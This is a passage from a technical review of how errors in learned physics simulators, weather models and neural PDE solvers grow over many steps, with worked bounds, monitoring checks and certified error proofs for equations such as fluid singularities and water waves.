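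| Close but false formula | The test error is low but stalls above the noise | Test outside the range of the data and in limiting cases |

Some formulas are much harder to recover from noisy data than others. The original AI Feynman recovered almost half of its 100 equations with 1% noise, but a few failed with noise above 0.001%. When data are noisy, even the true law has an $R^2$ below 1, so a longer formula with a higher score may only be fitting the noise. Aldeia and colleagues give Hubble's 1929 measurements of galaxies as an example.

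Extra inputs make the search for a formula much longer. One equation that AI Feynman failed to solve would have taken its brute-force search about 100 times the age of the universe. PySR can select the most important inputs before it starts, but this could discard an input that matters only in rare conditions.

Some quantities have no known short formula. The international standard for the properties of water and steam in power stations uses 34 fitted terms for liquid water alone. Such a formula is precise within its stated range, but its terms do not represent separate physical effects, so there is no reason to trust it beyond that range.

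### What a safety reviewer gains

A reviewer can check by hand that a short formula's units match, that it gives zero energy at zero speed, and that no denominator reaches zero within the operating range. Such checks by hand are impossible with thousands of network weights. The formula's exact slope is easy to calculate, and proving a bound on its output over a whole range of inputs is much easier than for a network.

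Some mistakes in a formula are obvious from reading it. In the latest SRBench, the formula closest to Newton's law of gravitation had an $R^2$ of 0.90 but did not include the distance between the two masses. A neural network that ignored the distance could have had the same score, and a reviewer would have needed further tests to notice.

But a readable formula can still be wrong. Udrescu and colleagues warn that people may trust a formula too much when they extrapolate it. At speeds up to a thousandth of the speed of light, $mv^2/2$ is correct to better than one part in a million. It has sensible units and behaves well at zero speed, and no one could tell from the data that it fails at higher speeds. Similarly, a formula fitted to mild reactor accidents could be very accurate and still omit the zirconium–steam reaction, which matters only at high temperatures. The reviewer therefore still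 needs tests near the safety limit, or a physical reason to believe that no new effect appears before it.

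## Predicting how errors grow over many steps

A rollout may apply the same network or formula thousands of times. An error that looks negligible in a one-step test can then ruin the result or stay negligible, depending on how old errors change from step to step and whether the new ones share a sign.

### From one step to many

Let $f$ be the exact rule that takes the true state $x_n$ to $x_{n+1}$, and let $g$ be the network. The rollout starts near $x_0$ and produces states $\hat{x}_n$. The difference after one more step splits into two parts:

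$$
\hat{x}_{n+1} - x_{n+1} = \underbrace{g(\hat{x}_n) - g(x_n)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} + \underbrace{g(x_n) - f(x_n)}_{\text{new error}}.
$$

Suppose the network magnifies any difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L$, and its one-step error on true states is at most $d$. Then the size of the error, $e_n$, satisfies

$$
e_{n+1} \le L\,e_n + d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n \le L^n e_0 + d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}).
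$$

*On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) derives the same recursion for the distance between two probability distributions. The error can also be split the other way, with $L$ describing the true system. Then $d$ has to cover the states that the rollout visits, which may lie outside the test data.

The table shows the bound for $d$ = 1e-4 and a perfect starting state.

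| Regime | $L$ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Growing | 1.01 | 0.017 | 210 | astronomically large |

In the damped regime, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds $d/(1-L)$. Heat spreading through a bar with fixed end temperatures behaves this way. In the growing regime, the error passes 1 after 464 steps. Real errors stop growing once the rollout is as wrong as a randomly chosen state, so the calculated error of 210 means only that the forecast is useless.

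The neutral regime applies to quantities that nothing pulls back to their correct value, such as elapsed time or the total energy of an isolated system. If every step adds an error of $10^{-4}$ with the same sign, the total error after 10,000 steps is 1. The Patriot's clock accumulated error this way, though its error per step was much smaller. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is $10^{-4} \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$.

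Most networks fall between these cases. If the one-step error has an average of $b$ and a random scatter of $s$, the total error after $n$ steps is about $nb$, give or take $s\sqrt{n}$. With $s$ = 1e-4 and $n$ = 10,000, a bias of 1e-6 contributes as much as the scatter. A root-mean-square test error would not reveal such a bias, so developers should also report the average signed error.

### How long a chaotic forecast lasts

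In a chaotic system, two almost identical states move apart exponentially on average. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate at which they do so:

$$
\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{|\delta_0|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta_0|},
$$

where $\delta_0$ is the initial difference and $\delta(t)$ the difference at time $t$. A positive $\lambda$ indicates chaos. The growth time $1/\lambda$ is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Since $\lambda$ is an average and $L$ is a worst case, a bound based on $L$ usually overstates the growth.

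An error that starts at $e_0$ reaches 1% after

$$
t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{0.01}{e_0}.
$$

If an error grows by a factor of $e$ every growth time, an initial error of 1e-6 reaches 1e-2 after $\ln(10^4)$, or 9.2, growth times. An initial error of 1e-12 takes $\ln(10^{10})$, or 23. Making the starting point a million times more accurate makes the forecast last only 2.5 times as long. Each extra digit of accuracy adds 2.3 growth times, or 4.6 days if the growth time is two days.

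The largest source of error limits how long a prediction stays accurate. If a network adds an error of 1e-4 at every step, the total error reaches 1e-2 in at most $\ln(100)$, or 4.6, growth times, even from a perfect starting state, and using double precision doesn't extend that time. Even a PINN trained to very high precision lost accuracy this way in the later intervals of the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem.

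### When rounding distorts the averages

Engineers often need accurate averages rather than one exact trajectory. For example, the average drag on a car matters more than the position of each eddy behind it, and two simulations can give about the same average drag even if they place every eddy differently. Most work on turbulence and molecular simulation relies on this.

*A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) showed that rounding can make long-run averages wrong too. Its example is the generalised Bernoulli map, which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant $\beta$ and drops the whole-number part. When $\beta = 2$, each step shifts the binary digits one place to the left and discards the first. For example, 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary, becomes 0.625, 0.25, 0.5 and then 0, where it stays. Every floating-point number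 has finitely many digits, so every run ends at 0 even though the true long-run average is 0.5, and more precision only delays this.

For most other values of $\beta$, the results are wrong in a less obvious way. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every run without randomness eventually enters a repeating cycle. Boghosian and colleagues traced all of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 to their cycles, then calculated the averages that an infinitely long simulation with infinitely many starting points would give. For $\beta = 3/2$ there were only ten cycles, the longest of which had 11,050 steps. Averages of powers of $x$ were wrong by up to 7.5% for $\beta = 3/2$ and up to 14% for $\beta = 4/3$.

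They argued that more precision would not cure this and that simulations of turbulence and molecules probably have the same problem. Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) found in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* that higher precision always improved the statistics for $\beta$ between 1 and 2. Only $\beta = 2$ and other even whole numbers failed at every precision. Li (2004) had likewise warned in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that the collapse does not directly carry over to most chaotic systems.

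Cycles get longer with more digits and much longer with more variables. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the longest cycle grows as the square root of the number of available floating-point numbers. For one variable between 0 and 1, that suggests about 33,000 steps in single precision and two billion in double precision. Klöwer and colleagues also tested Lorenz 96, a simple model of the atmosphere whose variables are arranged in a ring. In half precision, the longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables and 33 billion with nine. The statistics in half and double precision were almost identical, and adding variables improved them far more than adding digits. For a climate model with millions of variables, a cycle would be too long for any computer to reach.

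Rounding can still distort long simulations of small systems. Ah-Weng and Coveney tested the logistic map, $x \to 4x(1-x)$, by measuring how far the simulated distribution of $x$ was from the exact one. In single precision, the error was smallest after 95 steps, at 0.0005, and then rose to 0.097 in very long runs. In half precision, which has 11 significant bits, the smallest error was 0.0047, after only 14 steps. They therefore recommend collecting statistics from many short runs instead of one long one.

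Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct, helped in some tests and hurt in others. On one map, it reduced the final error about 165-fold with 24 significant bits but more than doubled it with 11.

An engineer simulating a large flow has little reason to worry about cycles. But some learned simulators compress the state to a few numbers before stepping it forward, which makes them more like the small maps. For these simulators, it is worth repeating a long run in double precision to check for cycles.

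### Learned simulators of fluids

A network trained on a coarse solver normally inherits that solver's errors. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, found exceptions, in which the network was closer to a more accurate reference than the solver that produced all its training data. They compare the two with the ratio

$$
\xi^{[t]} = \frac{\text{network's error after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{training solver's error after } t \text{ steps}},
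$$

measuring both errors against the better reference. The network is superior when the ratio is below 1.

The simplest case is a wave carried along at constant speed. The training solver is a standard first-order implicit method, which weakens and delays short waves. The learned model has only two weights and predicts each new value from the old values at that point and the one next to it. Suppose the wave moves half a grid cell per step and the training data contain only waves eight cells long. The two weights can then be calculated by hand, and the next table gives the errors after one step as a share of the wave's height.

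| Wavelength | Training solver | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cells | 5% | 13% |
| 8 cells (used in training) | 19% | 19% |
| 4 cells | 52% | 39% |

The model copies the solver exactly at the wavelength it was trained on. At other wavelengths it is too simple to copy the solver's errors, so it makes different ones, which are smaller for short waves and larger for long ones. The improvement on short waves comes from the model's form, since the training data contained no information about the better answer.

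Koehler and Thuerey also found superiority with several common architectures, including FNOs, U-Nets and transformers, on this equation and on Burgers' equation. In some cases a network is no better than the solver after one step but better after several, because its errors accumulate more slowly. They stress that the effect depends on the equation, the solver, the network and the length of the rollout. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a network will outperform its training solver on a new problem, and needs a more accurate reference to check, because comparing the network with that solver alone would make any improvement look like an error.

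The result also shows why one-step accuracy is a poor way to rank networks for long simulations. In the recursion, a network with a slightly larger $d$ can accumulate less error over many steps if its $L$ is smaller.

### Interatomic potentials

A common test of an atomic simulation is whether the total energy of an isolated system stays constant. It does, apart from small fluctuations due to the time step, if the forces are conservative, meaning that they are the slopes of a single energy function. Computing the slopes makes a network two to three times slower, so some recent models predict the forces directly, and these forces are only approximately conservative.

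In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) compared a direct and a conservative model on liquid water, using the same architecture, PET, and the same training data for both. The average force error was 24.8 millielectronvolts per ångström for the direct model and 19.4 for the conservative one. A developer might accept this increase of less than 30% in return for the direct model's extra speed.

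In a simulation of an isolated system, however, the water stayed at the same temperature with the conservative model but heated up by about 0.007 degrees per femtosecond with the direct model. These errors are all in the same direction, so they add up, and the water would be 70 degrees too hot after 10 picoseconds. With ORB, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this data set, the water heated up ten times faster than with the direct model.

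A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady, can hide the problem. Bigi and colleagues tried one that acts on each atom separately, but it held the temperature only when it acted so strongly that the molecules diffused about five times more slowly. A gentler thermostat that controls only the total kinetic energy kept ORB's average temperature within 1 degree of the 300-kelvin target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

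The simplest way to detect such forces uses their Jacobian $J$, the matrix of how each force component changes with each atomic coordinate. For conservative forces it is symmetric, so the ratio

$$
\frac{\lVert J - J^\top\rVert}{2\,\lVert J\rVert}
$$

is zero. It was 0.004 for the direct PET model and 0.015 for ORB, which matches the order in which they heated up.

Bigi and colleagues address this problem by training one network to produce both kinds of force. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and applies a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. The results were practically the same as with conservative forces throughout, and the simulation was only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone.

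Double precision would not stop this heating, because an asymmetry of 0.004 is about 30,000 times single precision's machine epsilon. The number format matters more when engineers check the energy. For 1,000 atoms of water, the total energy including all the electrons is about 690,000 electronvolts. At that size, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.06 electronvolts apart, roughly the kinetic energy needed to warm the atoms by half a degree. Subtracting the isolated atoms' energies, as is usually done, makes the gap more than 200 times smaller.

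Rounding the positions does less damage. Near 50 ångströms, adjacent single-precision numbers are about 4e-6 ångströms apart, while an oxygen atom at room temperature moves about 0.004 ångströms in a femtosecond. A reasonable compromise is to run the network in single precision and keep the positions, velocities and energy totals in double precision, which adds little computation.

### AI weather models

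For the atmosphere, the rule that each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by a fixed time eventually fails. Small errors in clouds and storms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore adds less time. If one more digit added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, no number of digits could add more than four days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and simulations suggest that it limits forecasts to about two weeks.

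Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models, including Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast. They started each model from five almost identical states, which differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared the results with ICON, a conventional weather model. No AI model reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, the differences between the states did not grow quickly at the start. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, and for some of these models the result changed between a CPU and a GPU.

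Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a version of Lorenz 96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect, with a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed fast, butterfly-like error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

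Leaving out the fast variables lowers $L$ in the recursion. The network can't follow each small eddy, but it learns their average effect and does not magnify errors in them. So a network can forecast well for days partly because it is less chaotic than the real atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days, but the 1-hour network's error growth looked more like the butterfly effect. This evidence is less clear because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, adding new errors at each one, and it also became unstable near the poles. In the Lorenz 96 tests, however, networks that took the shortest steps but were given only the slow variables still mostly lacked the butterfly effect, so the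 number of steps alone cannot explain the effect.

Newer models are designed to produce a range of forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 forecasts from each of four such models for a single starting date. In all four, the differences between forecasts extended to larger scales over time, as they should. But NeuralGCM's forecasts initially differed by less than a tenth of the expected amount at scales of about 400 kilometres, and the differences stayed below the expected level. The other three models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not transfer it from small scales to large ones as the conventional model did.

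None of this makes the forecasts inaccurate in ordinary use. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues started with larger differences, those differences grew at similar rates in AI and conventional models, and present-day measurements still leave fairly large uncertainties in the starting state. But the weather would look more predictable than it is if researchers used an AI model to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better measurements, or judged the model's confidence from very small changes to the starting state.

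### How to slow the growth

Built-in conservation laws remove the part of $d$ that changes a conserved quantity, so energy errors stay small instead of adding up. The benefit can be larger for positions. An error in a planet's energy also makes its speed wrong, so a steady energy drift makes its position error grow as the square of the number of steps. Without the drift, the position error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Conservation does not reduce $L$, so a chaotic trajectory still diverges, and it does not ensure that the energy function is correct.

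**Training on rollouts** means running the network for several steps during training and penalising the error at each one. The network then learns from inputs that contain its own errors, and training favours a smaller $L$ as well as a smaller $d$. According to Selz and Craig, GraphCast was trained on three-day rollouts and NeuralGCM on five-day rollouts.

Training on long rollouts of a chaotic system with a squared-error loss rewards blurred forecasts that understate extremes. Suppose the wind in ten days is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Always predicting +1 gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting 0 gives 1, although the wind is never 0. Models such as AIFS-ENS, one of the four that Chen and colleagues tested, reduce the blurring by training on the quality of a whole set of forecasts. A developer who needs accurate forecasts of extremes should still check them separately.

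**Regular correction by measurements** keeps $L$ and $d$ unchanged but stops the error from growing indefinitely. Suppose that every $k$ steps, the user moves the state a fraction $K$ of the way towards a measurement with an error of at most $m$. The error just after the correction is then at most

$$
(1-K)\left(L^k e + d\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}\right) + K m,
$$

where $e$ is the error just after the previous correction. The bound settles at a fixed level only if $(1-K)L^k$ is below 1.

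With $L$ = 1.01, $d$ = 1e-4, $K$ = 0.8 and $m$ = 0.005, correcting every 100 steps makes this product 0.54, and the error stays below about 0.06 however long the simulation runs. Without corrections, the bound passes 1 after 464 steps. If the user corrects every 200 steps instead, the product rises to 1.46 and the bound grows without limit. A better network would not change that, because the condition does not depend on $d$. The calculation assumes that the measurements cover the whole state. If the sensors miss a part where errors grow, the corrections may not control those errors.

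### What to monitor

A log-log plot of the error relative to a trusted reference after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps usually shows the growth regime. If the curve flattens, errors are damped. A slope of one half suggests random errors, and a slope of 1 suggests a constant bias. If the curve keeps getting steeper, plotting the logarithm of the error against time on a linear axis can help identify chaos, which gives a straight line with a slope of $\lambda$.

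Most long simulations run beyond the point where a reference exists, so the next table lists checks that don't need one while the simulation is running.

| Quantity to watch | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, mass or momentum of an isolated system | Steady drift | Biased one-step errors or non-conservative forces |
| Temperature of each type of atom | Different types settle at different temperatures | A thermostat is hiding an energy leak |
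| Several runs of a deterministic network from the same state | The runs separate | Numerical noise from the hardware or software |
| Runs from slightly different states | Much less spread than past forecast errors | The network damps differences too strongly |
| Energy at the shortest length scales | It builds up or drains away | Instability or blurring |
| Averages from one long run and many short ones | They disagree | Slow drift, or a repeating cycle |
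| Distance from the training data | It keeps rising | The measured $d$ no longer applies |

The limits for these checks should be calculated from the error the application can tolerate. If a water simulation can be off by at most 3 degrees after a nanosecond, its temperature can drift by at most 0.003 degrees per picosecond. The direct PET model drifted more than 2,000 times faster than that, so a trial run of a few picoseconds would have been enough to reject it.

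## Proving a bound on the error

Monitoring can reveal that a simulation has gone wrong, but a simulation that passes every check may still be inaccurate. A proof can rule this out. An a posteriori error bound is a proved upper limit on the error that the user can compute from the approximate solution without knowing the true one.

### Between the test points

A small error at a million test points does not prove that the error is small between them. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) show this for PINNs in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, using a smooth bump function that equals 1 at any chosen unsampled point but is zero at every sampled point, as are all its derivatives that the loss uses. Adding 50 times this bump to a predicted temperature changes the prediction by 50 degrees at the chosen point but leaves the training loss unchanged. A particular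 network may be unable to form such a narrow bump, but that would need its own proof. Andersen and Matsubara's PINN came fairly close to the bump example, since it satisfied its equation almost only at the collocation points.

To bound the error between test points, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the error can change, and proving that limit is the hard part. Suppose the test points lie 1 millimetre apart along a bar and the temperature error cannot change by more than 0.2 degrees per millimetre. Every point is within half a millimetre of a test point, so its error is at most 0.1 degrees larger than the error measured there.

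The 321 test runs in the cladding example provide a weaker, statistical guarantee, which avoids this difficulty. They bound how often the surrogate makes a large error, but not how large its worst error can be.

### A bound for a simple equation

Consider $-u'' = f$ between 0 and 1, with $u = 0$ at both ends. This is the earlier bar equation with a length and stiffness of 1. Suppose the network's solution $\hat{u}$ is also exactly zero at both ends, which the developer can ensure by multiplying the network's output by $x(1-x)$. The error $e = u - \hat{u}$ and the residual $r = f + \hat{u}''$ then satisfy

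$$-e'' = r, \qquad e(0) = e(1) = 0.$$

Let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ be the root-mean-square size over the interval. The bound takes three steps:

1. Multiply the equation by $e$ and integrate by parts. Since $e$ is zero at both ends, this gives $\lVert e'\rVert^2 = \int r e\,dx \le \lVert r\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$.
2. A function that is zero at both ends can only be large if its slope is large somewhere. The Poincaré inequality gives the exact limit, $\lVert e\rVert \le \lVert e'\rVert/\pi$.
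3. Combining the two gives $\lVert e'\rVert \le \lVert r\rVert/\pi$, and therefore

$$\lVert e\rVert \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\pi^2}.$$

A residual of 1e-6 therefore guarantees an L2 error of at most about 1e-7. No smaller factor would work, because a residual shaped like $\sin(\pi x)$ produces exactly this error. The maximum error has a similar bound. At any point $x$, $e(x)$ is the integral of $e'$ from the nearer endpoint, a distance of at most one half, so $|e(x)| \le \sqrt{1/2}\,\lVert e'\rVert$. With the same residual, the error is at most 2.3e-7 everywhere.

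The factor depends on the equation and can be much larger. For a vibrating bar, the equation becomes $-u'' - k^2u = f$, where $k$ rises with the frequency, and the factor is $1/(\pi^2 - k^2)$ for $k < \pi$. When $k^2 = 9.86$, just below the first resonance, the factor is 104, so a residual of 1e-6 can leave an error of about 1e-4.

For equations that evolve in time, the factor often grows. A typical bound for a system of ordinary differential equations with an exact starting state is

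$$|e(t)| \le \int_0^t e^{\ell(t-s)}\,|r(s)|\,ds,$$

where $\ell$ is an upper limit on the growth rate of small differences. If $\ell = 1$ and the residual is 1e-6, the bound is 0.022 after 10 units of time and 485 after 20. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives lower as well as upper bounds for such systems. A lower bound is useful because it can prove that a network is not accurate enough.

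### Bounding the residual everywhere

The bound for the bar uses the residual over the whole interval, but training measures it only at the collocation points. For a class of linear equations, a theorem in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) bounds the residual over the whole domain by the computed loss plus terms for the mismatch between the samples and the domain, with no assumption about the network. The user still has to bound those terms, and rounding can make the computed residual smaller than the true one.

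Interval arithmetic can deal with both the gaps and the rounding. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, gives the rule for addition:

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [\,a+c \text{ rounded down},\; b+d \text{ rounded up}\,].$$

In interval arithmetic with three-digit numbers, one third becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying by 3 and rounding the bounds outward gives [0.999, 1.01], which contains the exact answer, 1. Oscar Lanford used this method in 1982 for one of the first computer-assisted proofs in analysis.

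An interval can also represent a whole stretch of the domain, so a single calculation bounds the residual at every point in it. But the bound is often too wide. For $x - x^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$, because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. The true range is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the domain into 100 pieces narrows the computed range to between −0.01 and 0.26. With this simple approach, each further digit takes ten times as many pieces, so serious calculations use derivatives to get tight bounds with fewer pieces.

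### Nonlinear equations

A nonlinear equation may have several solutions or none, so a small residual does not even prove that a true solution exists nearby. Write the equation as $F(u) = 0$. The usual proof needs three numbers:

- $\delta$, an upper bound on the residual $\lVert F(\hat{u})\rVert$
- $K$, an upper bound on the inverse of $A$, the linearised problem at $\hat{u}$, which limits how much a small residual can change the solution
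- $M$, a limit on how fast the linearised problem changes as the solution moves away from $\hat{u}$

If $\hat{u} + e$ is a true solution, then $F(\hat{u}) + Ae + N(e) = 0$, where the nonlinear remainder $N(e)$ is no larger than $M\lVert e\rVert^2/2$. Rearranging gives

$$e = -A^{-1}\bigl(F(\hat{u}) + N(e)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side turns one guess for $e$ into another. If a guess is no larger than $2K\delta$, the next is no larger than $K\delta(1 + 2K^2M\delta)$, which is less than $2K\delta$ when $2K^2M\delta < 1$. Later guesses then stay within the same bound. Each step also brings any two such guesses closer together, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point. A true solution therefore exists within $2K\delta$ of $\hat{u}$. This is a version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem.

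The square root of 2 is a simple example, with $F(x) = x^2 - 2$ and the approximation 1.414. Here $\delta$ = 0.000604, $K = 1/2.828$ and $M = 2$, so $2K^2M\delta$ is about 0.0003. The theorem guarantees a root within 0.00043 of 1.414. The actual error is 0.00021.

This is why mathematicians want residuals near machine precision. The next table shows the largest $K$ for which the proof works when $M = 1$.

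| Residual bound $\delta$ | Largest $K$ |
|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 22 |
| 1e-7 | 2,200 |
| 1e-13 | 2.2 million |

Finding $K$ is usually the hardest step. A computer can invert a matrix for the first few hundred wave patterns in a solution, but the proof also has to cover the infinitely many shorter waves, and that requires mathematical analysis specific to the equation.

### Singularities in fluids

The best-known use of networks in this kind of work is the search for singularities, where a smooth flow develops an infinite velocity or gradient in a finite time. Researchers rescale space and time so that the growing flow becomes a fixed shape. In the one-dimensional Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) model, the quantity $\omega$, which plays the role of the fluid's local rotation, takes the form

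$$\omega(x,t) = \frac{1}{1-t}\,\Omega\!\left(\frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}\right).$$

The task is then to find a smooth profile $\Omega$ and a number $\lambda$ that satisfy a fixed equation. This is useful for unstable singularities, which ordinary time-stepping tends to miss because the slightest disturbance pushes the flow away from blow-up.

*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) used PINNs with Gauss–Newton and multi-stage training to find such profiles. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (Wang, Léger and colleagues, 2025) then improved the training by dividing the residual by the local steepness of the solution, so that the steepest regions don't dominate the loss. The table gives the order of magnitude of the largest residuals.

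| Equation and solutions | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, stable and first unstable | 1e-13 | 1e-13 |
| CCF, second unstable | 1e-7 | 1e-13 |
| Flow in porous media (2D), stable to third unstable | 1e-11 to 1e-8 | 1e-13 to 1e-11 |
| Flow in porous media (2D), fourth unstable | not found | found |
| Boussinesq (2D), stable to third unstable | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | not repeated |

In September, only two solutions of a one-dimensional model had reached 1e-13. The Boussinesq equations, which describe flow driven by differences in density, are the closest of the three to real fluids and had the largest residuals. All these residuals were measured on a grid and are not proved bounds.

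The November work shows that a residual can be much smaller than the error. At a fixed $\lambda$, several networks trained from different random starts all had residuals of about 1e-6, yet their solutions differed by about 1e-4 on average and 1e-3 in the steep region. If two solutions differ by 1e-3 at some point, one of them must be wrong there by at least 5e-4, hundreds of times its residual. With the new weighting, both the residuals and the differences fell to about 1e-8.

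Few proofs have followed directly from these networks. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues said a proof for the CCF model was in preparation, and no proof for the other unstable profiles seems to have appeared. Chen and Hou proved that the stable Boussinesq profile leads to a singularity. Wang and colleagues credit an earlier PINN with finding that profile first, but according to *Singularity Formation*, the proof used a profile that Chen and Hou computed by stepping the rescaled equations forward in time.

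Mathematicians have since settled some of the largest questions by other routes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI showed in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous flow, can blow up. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force, according to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby, the same strategy as in the previous section. It is unclear whether a network produced the approximation. With Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

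*On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) lists several other computer-assisted proofs in fluid mechanics, attributes them to classical numerical methods and calls networks "another promising route". Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) took that route in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, using a PINN to find an approximate singular profile in unbounded space and then converting it to splines for certification. They present the result as evidence, not proof. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026) reduces the remaining work to certifying a finite list of numerical conditions.

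### A certified water wave

In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) proved a bound on the residual of a neural network's solution. They studied steep, regular waves that travel across deep water under gravity and surface tension. They assumed that the fluid has no viscosity and that the flow is the same at every point along a crest. For such waves, Babenko's equation gives the surface height as a function of a single variable, $u$, which makes the problem one-dimensional.

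Their method has six steps:

1. **Search.** Three small networks, each with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, learn the wave's shape while training also adjusts its speed. The networks first reproduced three known families of waves. Starting from one of these, Shavit and colleagues then found waves that they believe nobody had computed before. The largest sampled residual at this stage was 1.5e-7.
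2. **Refinement.** Further networks correct the remaining error. The software then converts the result to a sum of cosines and adjusts the coefficients with Newton's method. The largest sampled residual fell to 2.0e-14.
3. **Freezing.** The final wave is a constant plus 150 cosine terms. The proof treats the stored coefficients as exact fractions, so converting them adds no rounding error.
4. **Checking the denominator.** The surface-tension term divides by a quantity that depends on the wave's slope. Interval arithmetic proves that this quantity is at least 0.344 everywhere, so the division is safe.
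5. **Bounding the residual on a grid.** The program encloses the residual and its derivatives at 2 million points, using 128-bit numbers. It adds an allowance for waves too short for the grid to resolve.
6. **Covering the gaps.** Between one grid point and the next, a Taylor series bounds the residual $R$ by

$$|R(u)| \le \sum_{m=0}^{6}\frac{U_m h^m}{m!} + \frac{C_7 h^7}{7!},$$

where $h$ is the grid spacing, $U_m$ bounds the $m$-th derivative at the grid point and $C_7$ bounds the seventh derivative everywhere. With such a small $h$, the last term stays below 1e-13 even if $C_7$ is as large as 1e29, so a very crude bound on that derivative is enough.

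The calculation proves that the residual is at most 1.78e-13 at every point of the wave. This bound is about nine times the largest sampled value, and most of the difference comes from the width of the intervals. The calculation took about 2 hours and 50 minutes, with eight programs running in parallel for most of that time.

Shavit and colleagues then used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify much of the mathematics behind the method, such as the Taylor argument. For this wave, however, the Lean proof assumes the two main numerical results, which are the bound on the denominator and the bound on the residual over one period. Lean then checks that these bounds hold for the whole repeating wave and imply the published numbers. It could therefore miss a mistake in the interval program, which a language model helped to write.

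The certificate bounds the residual of the 150-term sum, not of the network. It does not bound the error, so it does not prove that an exact water wave lies nearby. That proof would require $K$ and $M$ for this equation, which Shavit and colleagues leave to future work. The certificate does show that a residual near 1e-13 can be real rather than a product of rounding or a favourable choice of test points.

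### Bounds at single points

An engineer may need a guarantee at only one place, such as the point of highest stress. Anwer and colleagues provide such a guarantee for networks that predict values at the nodes of a finite-element mesh. The solution is linear between nodes, so it cannot have a hidden peak there.

For a linear problem, the finite-element equations have the form $AU = b$, where $U$ holds the values at the nodes. If the network predicts $U_\theta$, the residual is $r = AU_\theta - b$. The difference between the network's value and the finite-element solution at a chosen point is exactly

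$$g^\top r,$$

where $g$ comes from solving one more linear system of the same size. A second bound must then cover the difference between the finite-element solution and the true one.

Anwer and colleagues make that second bound fully computable only for a class of one-dimensional equations, which includes the bar equation. For a bar with a constant load of 1 and 100 equal elements, their formula bounds the maximum error at 0.00225, or 1.8% of the peak displacement. The actual maximum error of the finite-element solution is 0.0000125, about 180 times smaller. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the element size, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1e-6 would take about 225,000 elements.

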